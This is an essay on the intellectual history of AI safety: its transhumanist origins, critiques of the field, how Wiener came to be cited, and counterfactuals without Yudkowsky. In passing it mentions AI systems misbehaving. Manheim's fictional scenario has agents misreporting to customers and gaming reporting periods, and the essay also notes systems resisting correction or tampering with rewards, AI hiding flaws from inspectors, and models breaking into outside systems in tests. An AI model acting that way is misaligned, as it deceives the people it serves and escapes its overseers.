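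Gleiberman describes two ways in which transhumanists then presented their aims as humanitarian. One was to promise that the technology would save lives. She quotes Singularity Institute pages from 2002 that asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The other was to warn of catastrophe, for which her central text is Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom estimated that colonizing the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up colonization, because extinction would prevent all future lives, a far greater loss than delay.

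On this reasoning, never developing the technology would also be a catastrophe. Gleiberman therefore reads the warnings as "inoculation", a term for admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. People who warn about AGI appear responsible, and the public starts to discuss how to build it safely instead of whether to build it.

Gleiberman also uses grant records. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off a race among companies to build larger models. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave $1,145,000 to the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel and a colleague for safety work. Abbeel also co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. The grants show that safety money can go to people who are also making AI more capable. They are poor evidence of anyone's motives, and Gleiberman allows that the acceleration of AI may have been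 inadvertent.

The dates make it hard for Gleiberman's account to explain Yudkowsky. He circulated his draft on Friendly AI in April 2001, before Hughes wrote his strategy and before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste". Gleiberman describes Friendly AI as an optimistic project that "AI-safety" later replaced, but Yudkowsky's draft was already about keeping a superhuman machine from harming people. Hughes also seems to have meant "safe" in roughly the sense a regulator uses for a medicine, rather than as protection against a machine exterminating humanity. And in 2002 the Singularity Institute was still advertising the Singularity by name, which it probably wouldn't have done if safety was a disguise.

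The idea of inoculation is also hard to test, because if enthusiasm and warnings both promote AGI, nothing a transhumanist says can count against Gleiberman's reading. What people ask governments to do is better evidence. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, backed by a treaty that would permit military strikes, which is hard to see as salesmanship. Gleiberman's reading fits Bostrom better, since he said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Soares, too, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI and never realizing humanity's potential would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping people out.

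Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse", although she says she shares the concern about the dangers of new technology. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn against this kind of criticism when it attributes malign intent to AI safety's founding figures. Such criticism is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify some 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and it classed only 32 as active efforts to discredit the other side and 95.4 per cent as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields.

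### One tradition or several

Apolline Taillandier, a political theorist and historian, has studied transhumanism without setting out to criticize AI safety. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) draws on mainly American sources from the 1960s onward about cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. In them she found three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. All three seem to predict a grand cosmic destiny for humanity, but they involve different "liberal" ideas of who or what makes history happen.

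In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier go back to the First World War and again find various ideological configurations. The University of Cambridge's page *Apolline Taillandier* also lists her chapter "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat", a title that fits the change Gleiberman describes, though Gleiberman thanks her for comments on a draft. This research supports the critics on one important point, that transhumanism was a body of political thought with its own views about progress and who should direct it. A history that mentions only a mailing list leaves that out. But Taillandier's three futures are hard to fit into a single bundle.

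Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, makes a similar objection with living people as examples. Gebru and Torres's label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share some unusual premises, for instance that human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Brennan accepts that a label for the shared premises is useful to a confused outsider.

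Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. The objection seems right, though it applies more to the people who joined AI safety after 2014 than to the founders of the Singularity Institute, who held most of the beliefs.

### When an origin matters

Even a complete line of descent from Galton to Yudkowsky would not show that Yudkowsky is wrong about AI. Galton also introduced the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and students of machine learning can use them whatever his reasons for wanting them. Wiener reached the problem of a machine with the wrong purpose by thinking about game-playing programs and bottle factories. Because people can reach the argument from such different starting points, it does not depend on transhumanism, and they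 have to judge it by its premises.

Brennan goes further and says that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years. That explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about Soares's remark, and about a permanent ban on AGI, because one of them sees nothing tragic in a future where humanity stays on Earth and never builds AGI. The origin of a goal is useful evidence here because it can reveal a value so familiar to a community that nobody there argues for it any more.

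Origins also matter when people have to rely on someone else's judgement. A minister who cannot follow the technical argument and accepts an expert's estimate of the risk has good reason to ask how the expert arrived at it and who pays for the work. Gleiberman's grant records are relevant here, though much less so for someone who could check the argument directly.

### Accidents in complex systems

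Gebru and Torres also make an argument about testing that doesn't depend on history. As Jaiswal reports it, nobody can design appropriate tests for a system that is supposed to perform any task, so such a system is unsafe, and developers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead. A safety engineer might argue the same way, since safety engineers identify hazards, work out how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the overall risk.

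The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems like nuclear power plants will sometimes fail badly however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and faults spread too quickly for people to understand and stop them. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a property of the whole system. Every component can meet its specification and the system can still cause a disaster, because the specification was wrong or the components interact badly. Wiener's fast machine with the wrong purpose partly combines these ideas, since it acts too quickly for people to stop it and does what it was wrongly specified to do.

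Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make the most detailed case for seeing AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering. They object to the common view that the field is mainly about existential risk. They argue that this view may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

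Their evidence is a systematic review. In November 2023 they searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383.

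Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning that a system performs badly on corrupted or unusual data. A lack of monitoring was second, and misspecification, meaning mistakes about what a system is supposed to do, was third. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which covers systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They compare the common concerns with reliability in aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice.

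The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed research on safe AI is much broader than its public image. But the search partly determined the result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it turns up many papers on noisy data, though later screening removed some of them. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and one would expect to find much of the work on existential risk there.

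The case is weaker as a claim about origins. A similarity between robust classifiers and reliable aircraft doesn't show that the classifiers' builders learned from aviation. The review's 11 starting papers include "Concrete Problems" and the 2015 article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which both discuss the work of FHI or MIRI. So even a review that plays down existential risk had to start partly from papers connected with the people who worried about it.

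*Studying People to Study AI* cites Perrow among the field's older roots. It also says that AI safety expanded to include system safety in response to criticism that it was too narrow, citing examples from 2022 and 2023. This suggests that much of safety engineering entered the field fairly late. Engineers may have had many of the right ideas first, but that would make them precursors of AI safety, and the people who organized the field seem to have learned little from them at the start.

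### A different definition, a different founder

Two papers in 2025 argued for a broader meaning of "AI safety", but they disagree about engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want to place the field within technological safety. *What Is AI Safety?* defends a broad conception in which a project's methods don't determine whether it counts as AI safety. It rejects an "Engineering Conception", which counts only work that applies the methods of safety engineering, because this would exclude many proposals for regulation, as well as philosophical arguments about what goals a machine might have.

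It rejects the Catastrophic Conception for similar reasons. Most technical safety research uses present systems, and the same method can show how a model works whether the worry is bias or extinction. If the field automatically puts catastrophe first, it may miss better ways to reduce harm and leave experts on present harms out of policy discussions. Companies could also talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation. Gebru and Torres describe this danger too.

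There is still a good case for the narrower definition. *What Is AI Safety?* itself says that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous, agentic AI. An AI system might hide its flaws from an inspector, which a bridge cannot do. Engineers also learn a great deal from accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. If a problem is this unusual, the people working on it can reasonably have their own name, meetings and funding.

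A separate field can also protect work that would otherwise lose out. Companies have commercial reasons to fix a classifier that fails on noisy images, and people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly can complain or sue. Future victims of a catastrophe can do neither. *What Is AI Safety?* replies that work on catastrophes would still get priority under the broad definition if it deserved it, though the paper suspects that it deserves no more than other work. This assumes that funders can compare a measurable reduction in bias with a small change in the chance of extinction, when they may well prefer whatever they can measure. The narrow definition suits a specialism within AI safety better than the whole field, because it would leave out a lot of work that people already call AI safety.

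The definition largely decides who can be the founder.

| What "AI safety" means | Where its history would start |
|---|---|
| Preventing any harm from AI | Wiener, who wrote about unemployment as well as machines with the wrong purpose |
| Applying safety engineering to AI | Perrow and Leveson as precursors, with "Concrete Problems" as an early research agenda |
| Preventing catastrophe from advanced AI | Good for the idea, Yudkowsky for sustained work, Bostrom for academic recognition |
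| The cautious wing of a movement to create posthuman minds | The Extropians, with Huxley as a precursor |

The second definition would exclude Yudkowsky and Bostrom from the field's beginning, since neither *Creating Friendly AI* nor the orthogonality thesis is engineering in this sense. The fourth keeps both men near the centre but describes what they founded differently.

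## Whether the early writers caused the later field

Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky spent years preparing for one. Russell now lectures about machines with the wrong purpose, which Wiener warned about in 1960. These facts don't show that Good influenced Yudkowsky or that Wiener influenced Russell. People who date a field from the first statement of its ideas don't need to show influence, because by their definition Wiener was early whether or not anyone read him. But most people who hear that Turing, Wiener and Good started AI safety will take it to mean that today's field grew out of their work. That claim needs evidence of *transmission*, a documented path by which an earlier text or person influenced a later one.

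Citations are the usual evidence of influence, but writers often reach their conclusions first and then find earlier work to cite in support. People can also say what they read and how it influenced them, if they remember correctly. Letters, emails and drafts are better evidence because they were written at the time. Shared membership of a mailing list shows only that one person could have heard an idea from another. Wording can also reveal copying, since two people who misquote a sentence in the same way probably got it from the same source.

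Similar examples are much weaker evidence of influence. Wiener explained his worry with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, and so did Russell in his 2014 reply to Lanier, but either could have got it from Goethe or Walt Disney. Minsky is a closer case. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, he warned that people who let a servant choose the means may learn too late that the servant has misread their goals. He also thought a slight accident of design could be enough to make very powerful machines put their own goals first. Yudkowsky chose his career while reading a later Vinge collection named after the same novella, but nobody has shown that he knew Minsky's afterword when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*.

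### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The best-documented path runs from Good through Vinge to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser's 2012 narrative supplies most of the steps and relies partly on "Eliezer, the person", an autobiographical page by Yudkowsky.

| Step | Evidence | Does it rest on Yudkowsky's memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge takes up Good's intelligence explosion, by 1993 | Vinge's essay quotes Good | No |
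| The teenage Yudkowsky reads Vinge and chooses his life's work | Yudkowsky's autobiographical page | Entirely |
| Yudkowsky writes "Staring into the Singularity", 1996 | The essay | No |
| He comments on Vinge's essay in a discussion that Hanson organizes, 1998 | Hanson's edited record | No |
| A disagreement there prompts him to start a text on building AI | Muehlhauser's account | Probably |
| The draft becomes "Coding a Transhuman AI", by 2000 | The text | No |
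| He and the Atkinses discuss an organization in May 2000 and found it in July | Muehlhauser's account and the founding records | Partly |

Hanson had invited 34 people, including Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky thought that Max More, a founder of the Extropians, underestimated how different from people an AI would probably be, and this prompted him to start writing. Readers can check Hanson's record to see whether the two disagreed, but only Yudkowsky could know that the disagreement made him start writing.

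The dates are a problem for the usual version of the chain, which puts Vinge's 1993 essay between Good and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says the passage that decided his life was on page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, published in 1987. In it, Vinge describes trying to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and falling into "an abyss", because nobody can predict what happens once there are minds greater than ours. He presents this as something he ran into himself, and doesn't mention Good. The 1993 essay shows that he had read Good by then, but he may well have had the idea before reading him.

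Yudkowsky had read Good's words by 1998, in the essay he was commenting on. By then he had been writing about the Singularity for two years. He would quite possibly have done much the same if Good had never published on the subject.

The chain passed on Good's expectation that machines would soon outthink people, but not much of his worry about controlling them. Vinge did warn in his essay that people could not safely confine a machine that thought a million times faster than they did, because over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Yudkowsky discussed this essay in 1998, but two years later he still wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. So the path from Good does much more to explain why the Singularity Institute existed than why it turned to safety.

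Good had a more direct effect on Muehlhauser, who wrote in 2012 that he had read Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine before he knew what "transhumanism" or "the Singularity" meant. He thought it was probably correct, wondered how he could have missed the implication, and concluded, "That changes everything." He began running the institute in 2011. This is one man's recollection, but it describes someone reading Good's own words and then changing his career. It also shows that an early text can influence a field long after the field has begun, so Good helped cause AI safety's growth, though this does not make him its origin.

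### Conversations without a record

Some of the most important conversations may have left no public trace, because subscribers kept the early posts on the Extropians' list private. Muehlhauser's timeline dates the end of the private period to 1998, and he called getting everyone's permission to publish nearly impossible. Wei Dai then noticed that the files Muehlhauser had collected included posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why these were supposed to be private. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

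The correction helps historians of Yudkowsky, whose earliest well-known essay dates from 1996. It helps less with Hanson, who joined the list when it opened, or with Bostrom, who joined in 1995 and learned about AI and mind uploading there. Bostrom may have first become interested in the dangers of AI through messages that outsiders cannot read. Muehlhauser also mentions earlier conversations at MIT's AI laboratory, which nobody recorded. No document shows a spoken tradition leading from Wiener, who spent his career at MIT, to the Extropians, though one is conceivable.

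The gap between discussion and publication makes it hard to tell which of the early writers had an idea first. According to Muehlhauser, people on the Extropians' list and on SL4, a later list of Yudkowsky's, discussed Friendly AI long before academic publications made it better known. They also discussed "oracle AI", which would only answer questions, and "nanny AI", which would hold back more dangerous machines. Whoever published the first paper on one of these ideas may only have been the first to write it up.

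### How Wiener entered the history

Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline has no entry for Wiener, while Wikipedia's history of AI safety opened with him in late 2026. Wiener's name does appear in a comment that Muehlhauser added less than half an hour after posting the timeline. The comment quotes at length from Versenyi's 1974 article "Can robots be moral?". Versenyi was trying to solve what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", that people want machines to be both independent and subservient. He concluded that people could make robots perfectly safe only if they knew all their own purposes exactly, including in every future situation.

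Versenyi drew on Wiener to make a point about how complicated human values are, and Yudkowsky later made a similar one. Wiener therefore influenced at least one early writer on how to make robots safe, but his influence seems to stop there. Muehlhauser named Versenyi's article among the works that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited but didn't. Wiener was not even on that list.

Wiener attracted more attention in 2013. Kaj Sotala's LessWrong essay *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* opened with Wiener's 1956 remark about a few thousand people being able to threaten millions with destruction. In May, the *New York Times* article *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) described the rediscovery of Wiener's 1949 essay.

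MIRI had asked Jonah Sinick to find out how well people in the past had planned for events decades away. Wiener came up almost by accident in the emails in Muehlhauser and Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013). On 1 July, Sinick was working through the scientists in Sotala's essay and asked whether he should look further into Wiener's 1960 article. Muehlhauser replied eight minutes later that he should. Muehlhauser didn't know whether Wiener had done anything specific about his concerns, but called Wiener "clearly one of the first people writing about the problem".

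Muehlhauser added that Wiener's sentence about machines doing what people ask them to do, and not what they ought to ask, "would have made Yudkowsky proud". The sentence is from the 1949 essay, which had been public for about six weeks when he wrote, so he had very likely met it through the newspaper's discovery. Both men spelled the name "Weiner". Neither the misspelling nor the compliment suggests that they saw him as a predecessor whose work they had long known.

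Sinick published his comparison the same month, in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. He compared passages from the 1960 article with *Creating Friendly AI* and an essay by Yudkowsky on why wishes are hard to state. He also compared Wiener with a current debate on whether people would build AI as a tool or as an agent that acts by itself. He found a "strong overlap" and was right, but he was reading Wiener with Yudkowsky's work already in mind.

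When Wiener entered MIRI's discussions in 2013, he served mainly as an example of how forecasts go wrong, and MIRI did not adopt him as a founder. Sinick's next post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, examined Wiener's prediction that automation would cause a depression worse than that of the 1930s. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), which summarized the project in September, described his concerns about automation as naive in retrospect.

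Russell is the obvious candidate for the person who led the field to treat Wiener as an ancestor. In slides for a 2016 MIRI colloquium, he quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, then cited King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell (2017) used the quotation again in slides for a January conference, this time after Turing's 1951 remark that the danger was something that could give people anxiety. These talks came three years after the emails, so Russell did not introduce Wiener to MIRI. He may have learned of the article from people there, or known it for decades, since it appeared in *Science*.

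There is better evidence that Wikipedia's article on AI alignment got its Wiener quotation through Russell. In the text Sinick copied in 2013, Wiener writes of a machine that people "cannot efficiently interfere" with once they have started it. Russell's slides have "cannot interfere effectively", leave out the next part of the sentence, and stop before Wiener's closing phrase about "a colorful imitation". Wikipedia has the same altered wording and the same omissions, and it cites a work by Russell as well as Wiener's article for the quotation. Both could have copied from a third person, but Wikipedia's editors most likely read Wiener in Russell's version.

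Wikipedia's article on AI safety needs a different explanation, because the sentence about defiance at the start of its history comes from Wiener's essay *The Machine Age* (1949). According to the online archive Monoskop, the scholar who found the essay was researching the philosopher Karl Popper, so the article has its opening because of an accidental discovery. The essay could not have influenced Yudkowsky or Bostrom when they began, unless one of them had gone through Wiener's papers at MIT.

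Other scholars had never forgotten Wiener. Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, named him the founder of computer ethics and dated that field to Wiener's work on an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. Bynum published this in the summer the Singularity Institute began, so anyone there who looked for earlier work on the ethics of computers could have found Wiener. Nobody seems to have done so, which is evidence that the Extropians' circle and academic computer ethics had little to do with each other. Wiener was a precursor of AI safety but had almost no documented influence on its beginning. He has influenced the field since about 2016, mainly by giving researchers a respectable way to introduce a problem they were already working on.

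### Who else would have thought of it

The early writers may mostly not have caused the later field, but Yudkowsky, who helped start it, has suggested that a great deal depended on him. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he said he had worked these reasons out from "the null string", meaning without first being given a persuasive argument by someone else. He doubted that people who had waited for such an argument would do real alignment work. He also took it as a bad sign that, 21 years after he began, he was still the one who had to write the list.

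In a discussion of this standard on LessWrong, one reader complained that nobody could meet it, because the only way to find researchers is to explain why the field matters, and hearing the explanation disqualifies them. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the standard might be unfair to individuals, but we could still learn something about humanity from it. People could have discussed all the basic ideas widely in the 1960s, the defender argued, or dozens could have come up with them independently, but neither happened. The defender did give Bostrom at least partial credit for independently having similar worries, and named Wiener and Good as well.

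Bostrom's case is stronger than "partial credit" suggests. In his 1997 paper "Predictions from Philosophy?", he asked whether people could program a superintelligence in advance to be good, and whether it could outwit them to serve its own aims despite strict precautions. Three years later, Yudkowsky proposed building such a machine as soon as possible. Another participant in the discussion thought Yudkowsky saw the importance of alignment only after arguing online with people like Bostrom. If so, the idea may have come from a group rather than one person.

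Bostrom had been on the Extropians' list for two years when the paper appeared, and other subscribers may have raised the same questions. Because the archive is private, it's impossible to say how independent he was. But the dates do show that his paper didn't depend on Yudkowsky becoming a safety advocate first.

Yudkowsky also built on earlier work, at least for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he credits Vinge with showing him. The defender conceded being unsure whether Vinge's or Good's arguments had helped persuade him of it. Independence is more plausible for the later steps, such as the claim that a machine's intelligence won't make it good.

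The defender also said that Yudkowsky had withheld some arguments for years, partly to see whether anyone else would produce them. This is a weak test, because someone who thought of the same argument and also kept it quiet would look like someone who had never thought of it. Another reader pointed out that anyone likely to invent these ideas today will probably read about them on LessWrong first. One participant compared Yudkowsky with Newton and Darwin, whose insights other people could also have had much earlier, and asked why this should mean that only a founder can make progress. The comparison is apt, because Leibniz also developed the calculus and Wallace also proposed natural selection.

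Muehlhauser hoped his timeline would help people estimate how often thinkers reach these conclusions independently. But a list of people who worried about AI cannot provide a rate, because it leaves out everyone who thought about AI and did not worry. The day Muehlhauser posted it, a reader called Dmytry told him he was creating a "cherry picked set". When Muehlhauser asked who had criticized the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion before 1993, Dmytry replied by asking who had criticized God before theists began to promote the notion. It is a good reply, since people rarely publish objections to an idea they have never heard of.

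Some writers on the list were also not independent of each other. Good worked with Turing during the war, and Vinge had read Good by 1993. Counting the three as separate discoverers would exaggerate how readily the idea occurs to people.

### Manheim's world without Yudkowsky

In "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline", posted on LessWrong in October 2025, David Manheim tried to imagine how AI would have developed without Yudkowsky's influence. Some people blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for starting the race to build AGI by getting the founders and funders of the leading companies interested in it. Manheim disputes their usual assumption that there would otherwise have been more time to make AI safe.

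In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, Hinton and Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Researchers still discover how to train large neural networks, but later. Cloud companies introduce language models in 2021 as "Language Parroting Systems" and sell them as dull, profitable infrastructure, and "aligning" a model means making it match a customer's brand.

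Systems then start to fail, but nobody connects the failures. In 2025 a telecom company's AI agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologizes and buys a dashboard. The following year, an agent in charge of warehouse robots postpones repairs until just after a reporting period ends, so an excellent quarter is followed by a bad month. Because the failures cost money, a few laboratories begin to study why systems pursue the wrong objective. By 2027, spending on larger models has caught up. People don't see safety as urgent until 2028, when it is probably too late.

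Manheim says that none of this is evidence, but the story is still a useful argument against assuming that a slower start would have been safer. If companies find out late that bigger models work better, they can advance faster on the better chips available by then, with no body of safety research to draw on.

The main objection in the comments was that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like the real one. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and novelists had written about robots taking over for decades. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky sped up AI progress by introducing founders to funders, but that others would have made similar introductions a little later. The commenter guessed that without the two writers, AI progress would be six months to a year behind, with less attention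 to doom and less alignment work.

Manheim's side replied by pointing to solar power, which people largely abandoned for a couple of decades although it worked. They argued that a technology does not advance just because it is possible, and that founders can influence a company's priorities for a long time. Another commenter suggested that society might have ended up on the same course anyway, for example after companion chatbots drove users to suicide and politicians asked what values the machines had. The commenter then dropped the idea because real chatbot scandals had not produced much effort of that kind.

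Manheim's largest assumption is that Hinton's and Russell's concern came from Yudkowsky, so that removing him from history removes it too. Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom, but according to CSER he was also worried by the pace of research. Hinton said in 2023 that the abilities of language models had changed his mind. Both men might have spoken up later without LessWrong, and because they are so famous, there would then have been much more public discussion of AI risk than Manheim imagines.

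### No field, a later field or a different field

Arguments about Yudkowsky's importance often mix up three claims. One is that without him nobody would have founded a field of AI safety. It would support this claim if people who had no contact with him had failed to see the problem or act on it, but many did see it, including Bostrom and Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics. Warwick predicted in 1997 that machines would surpass people within a couple of decades and threaten their existence. Even Manheim's scenario ends with laboratories studying faulty objectives and with general alarm about safety, so the field still forms in it, but late.

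Fewer people acted on the problem than saw it. Good called for an association in 1970, but thirty years passed before the Singularity Institute was founded, or twenty-one if one counts the Extropians. That delay is the best evidence that the field needed someone unusual to start it. However, nobody in those decades had a machine that made the danger look close. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. A field would very probably have formed to study such behaviour even without the early writers, though perhaps under another name.

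The claim that the field would have come later has better support. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that Bostrom's forthcoming book aimed to organize a decade of work, some of it unpublished, from the Singularity Institute and FHI. The book, *Superintelligence*, then helped persuade Russell. Without Yudkowsky's part in that decade of work, the book would probably have appeared later or been less convincing. In the discussion of "AGI Ruin", a researcher on the theory of agents said that without Yudkowsky they might be doing similar mathematics for biology or for making AI more capable. The researcher added that they would not have looked for the arguments about AI risk on their own, though the arguments seemed obviously correct once someone pointed them out.

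A survey of how today's researchers came to the subject could provide better evidence than such remarks. It would not show how much later the field would have started without the early writers, because someone else might have recruited the same people a year or ten years later. The estimate of six months to a year in the comments on Manheim's post doesn't answer this either, since it is about progress in AI, not safety research. A late start for safety would also matter less if AI itself had come equally late. The important quantity is how much time safety researchers have before AI becomes dangerous, and nobody in these discussions has a good way to calculate it.

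The remaining claim is that the field would have been different without the early writers, and academic machine ethics is a useful comparison. It developed with little contact with Yudkowsky's circle and kept mostly to limited machines, which suggests that academics left alone would probably have studied those, at least before deep learning. Yudkowsky's circle held a workshop and ran a mailing list on decision theory because he thought a Friendly AI would need it, and it is hard to imagine many computer scientists starting there.

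In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one member said that people would have taken up AI safety even without Yudkowsky and the other early participants, but credited them with changing the field's character. This member thought that without the rationalists' habits of argument, many people in the field would have followed fashionable ideas, avoided offending their allies and been too frightened to think clearly. Manheim agreed. Others thought that effective altruists, and the charity evaluator GiveWell in particular, had contributed careful habits of their own.

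Several replies were less flattering. One commenter warned that most subcultures consider themselves unusually virtuous, so members should discount their own impressions. Another thought the description of the bad alternative fit the actual field rather well, because so many of its members work for AI companies and avoid criticizing them. A third worried that language models have learned from the community's writings to expect hostility between AI and people.

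One participant suspected that the community had mostly attracted people who already cared about good reasoning, and had done less to improve its members' reasoning. It may have done both, but each implies a different kind of influence for Yudkowsky. If he mainly attracted careful people, then without him they would have been just as careful in another field, perhaps climate science or finance, and AI safety would have had to rely on whoever else joined. If he mainly taught them to be careful, some of that care would not have existed at all. Old forum posts might help to separate the two effects, because they show how people argued when they first arrived and a few years later.

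## Whether being early shows foresight

Wiener influenced hardly anyone in AI safety before 2013, but he may still have been right. People who cite the early writers often care less about who influenced whom than about whom to trust now. They argue that certain people warned about advanced AI when few others took it seriously, that events have proved them right, and that everyone should therefore give extra weight to what they expect next. The last step of this foresight claim is usually the weakest, because someone can be right about one thing and wrong about several others, and their next forecast may have more in common with the ones they got wrong.

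The best recent version comes from a former sceptic, Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists as a journalist. So many people there wanted to talk about AI that he wrote an article for Vox, worrying that a movement that could help poor people and animals was losing itself in speculation about a technology that didn't exist. He now finds it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

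Matthews says the people he dismissed were right that AI could prove hugely important, that it would probably improve quickly and might well transform society, and that helping society adapt was therefore among the best uses of a career. He does not credit them with a correct estimate of the danger, since they disagreed about that then and still do. He is very sceptical that AI will soon produce economic growth of 30 per cent a year or run robot factories in the desert, but he now listens to such predictions, which he would have dismissed outright in 2015.

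He had also taken the silence of mainstream institutions as a sign that there was little to worry about. Some computer scientists had already commented in the open letter of January 2015, but its mild wording could easily have left him unmoved.

From all this, Matthews concludes that he should trust "this specific community of people" much more than he did. He works for Open Philanthropy, now under another name, which funds AI safety, and he says so. His evidence is of two kinds. One is what became of people he remembers meeting in 2015. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. But Matthews doesn't remember everyone he met, and he is more likely to remember those who became well known. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to full-time work on AI safety.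 Their careers do show that AI became important. (Whether the warnings themselves did harm, which henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, takes up in reply, is a separate matter.)

The other kind of evidence is better because it consists of dated forecasts. Matthews reports that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main mistake was underestimating AI companies' revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. These forecasts are good reasons to consult such people about the industry's next year or two. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, and none of the three forecasters wrote the early warnings.

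Nathan Lambert, a former senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar distinction in September 2026, in remarks to the Washington Post that the Greek news site Reporter.gr relayed. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would take over the work of software engineers, Lambert had not taken him seriously, but AI now writes all of Lambert's code. He credited AI safety advocates with remarkable long-term foresight about technology, but said that being right about recent technical trends does not mean someone's more speculative forecasts will come true.

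It therefore helps to judge three predictions separately: that powerful AI would come, how and when people would build it, and that it would be catastrophic.

### That powerful AI would come

The early writers predicted AI's progress well. In 1993 Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". *How's that Singularity coming along?* (jed, 2006) quoted this prediction when nearly half that time had passed. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, but Vinge was far closer than anyone who thought the idea was fantasy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents became able to automate programming tasks that take hours. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

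However, many people who weren't worried about AI also predicted that it would become powerful. If expecting powerful AI earns someone trust, Goertzel, who saw little existential risk in it, deserves as much as Yudkowsky. Expecting powerful AI also doesn't make someone a good forecaster in general. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the blogger Dan Luu recalls his 2022 review of predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known predictors of the Singularity. He found that both their predictions and their reasoning were generally wrong.

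The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, draws a narrower lesson than Matthews from a similar change of mind. Results he saw during the pandemic convinced him, and he then took a temporary post at OpenAI. He thinks progress in AI "has been almost entirely empirical". If he is right, the early believers may have reached a true conclusion without a reliable method. They would still deserve credit, but there would be less reason to trust the same method next time.

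### How people would build it, and when

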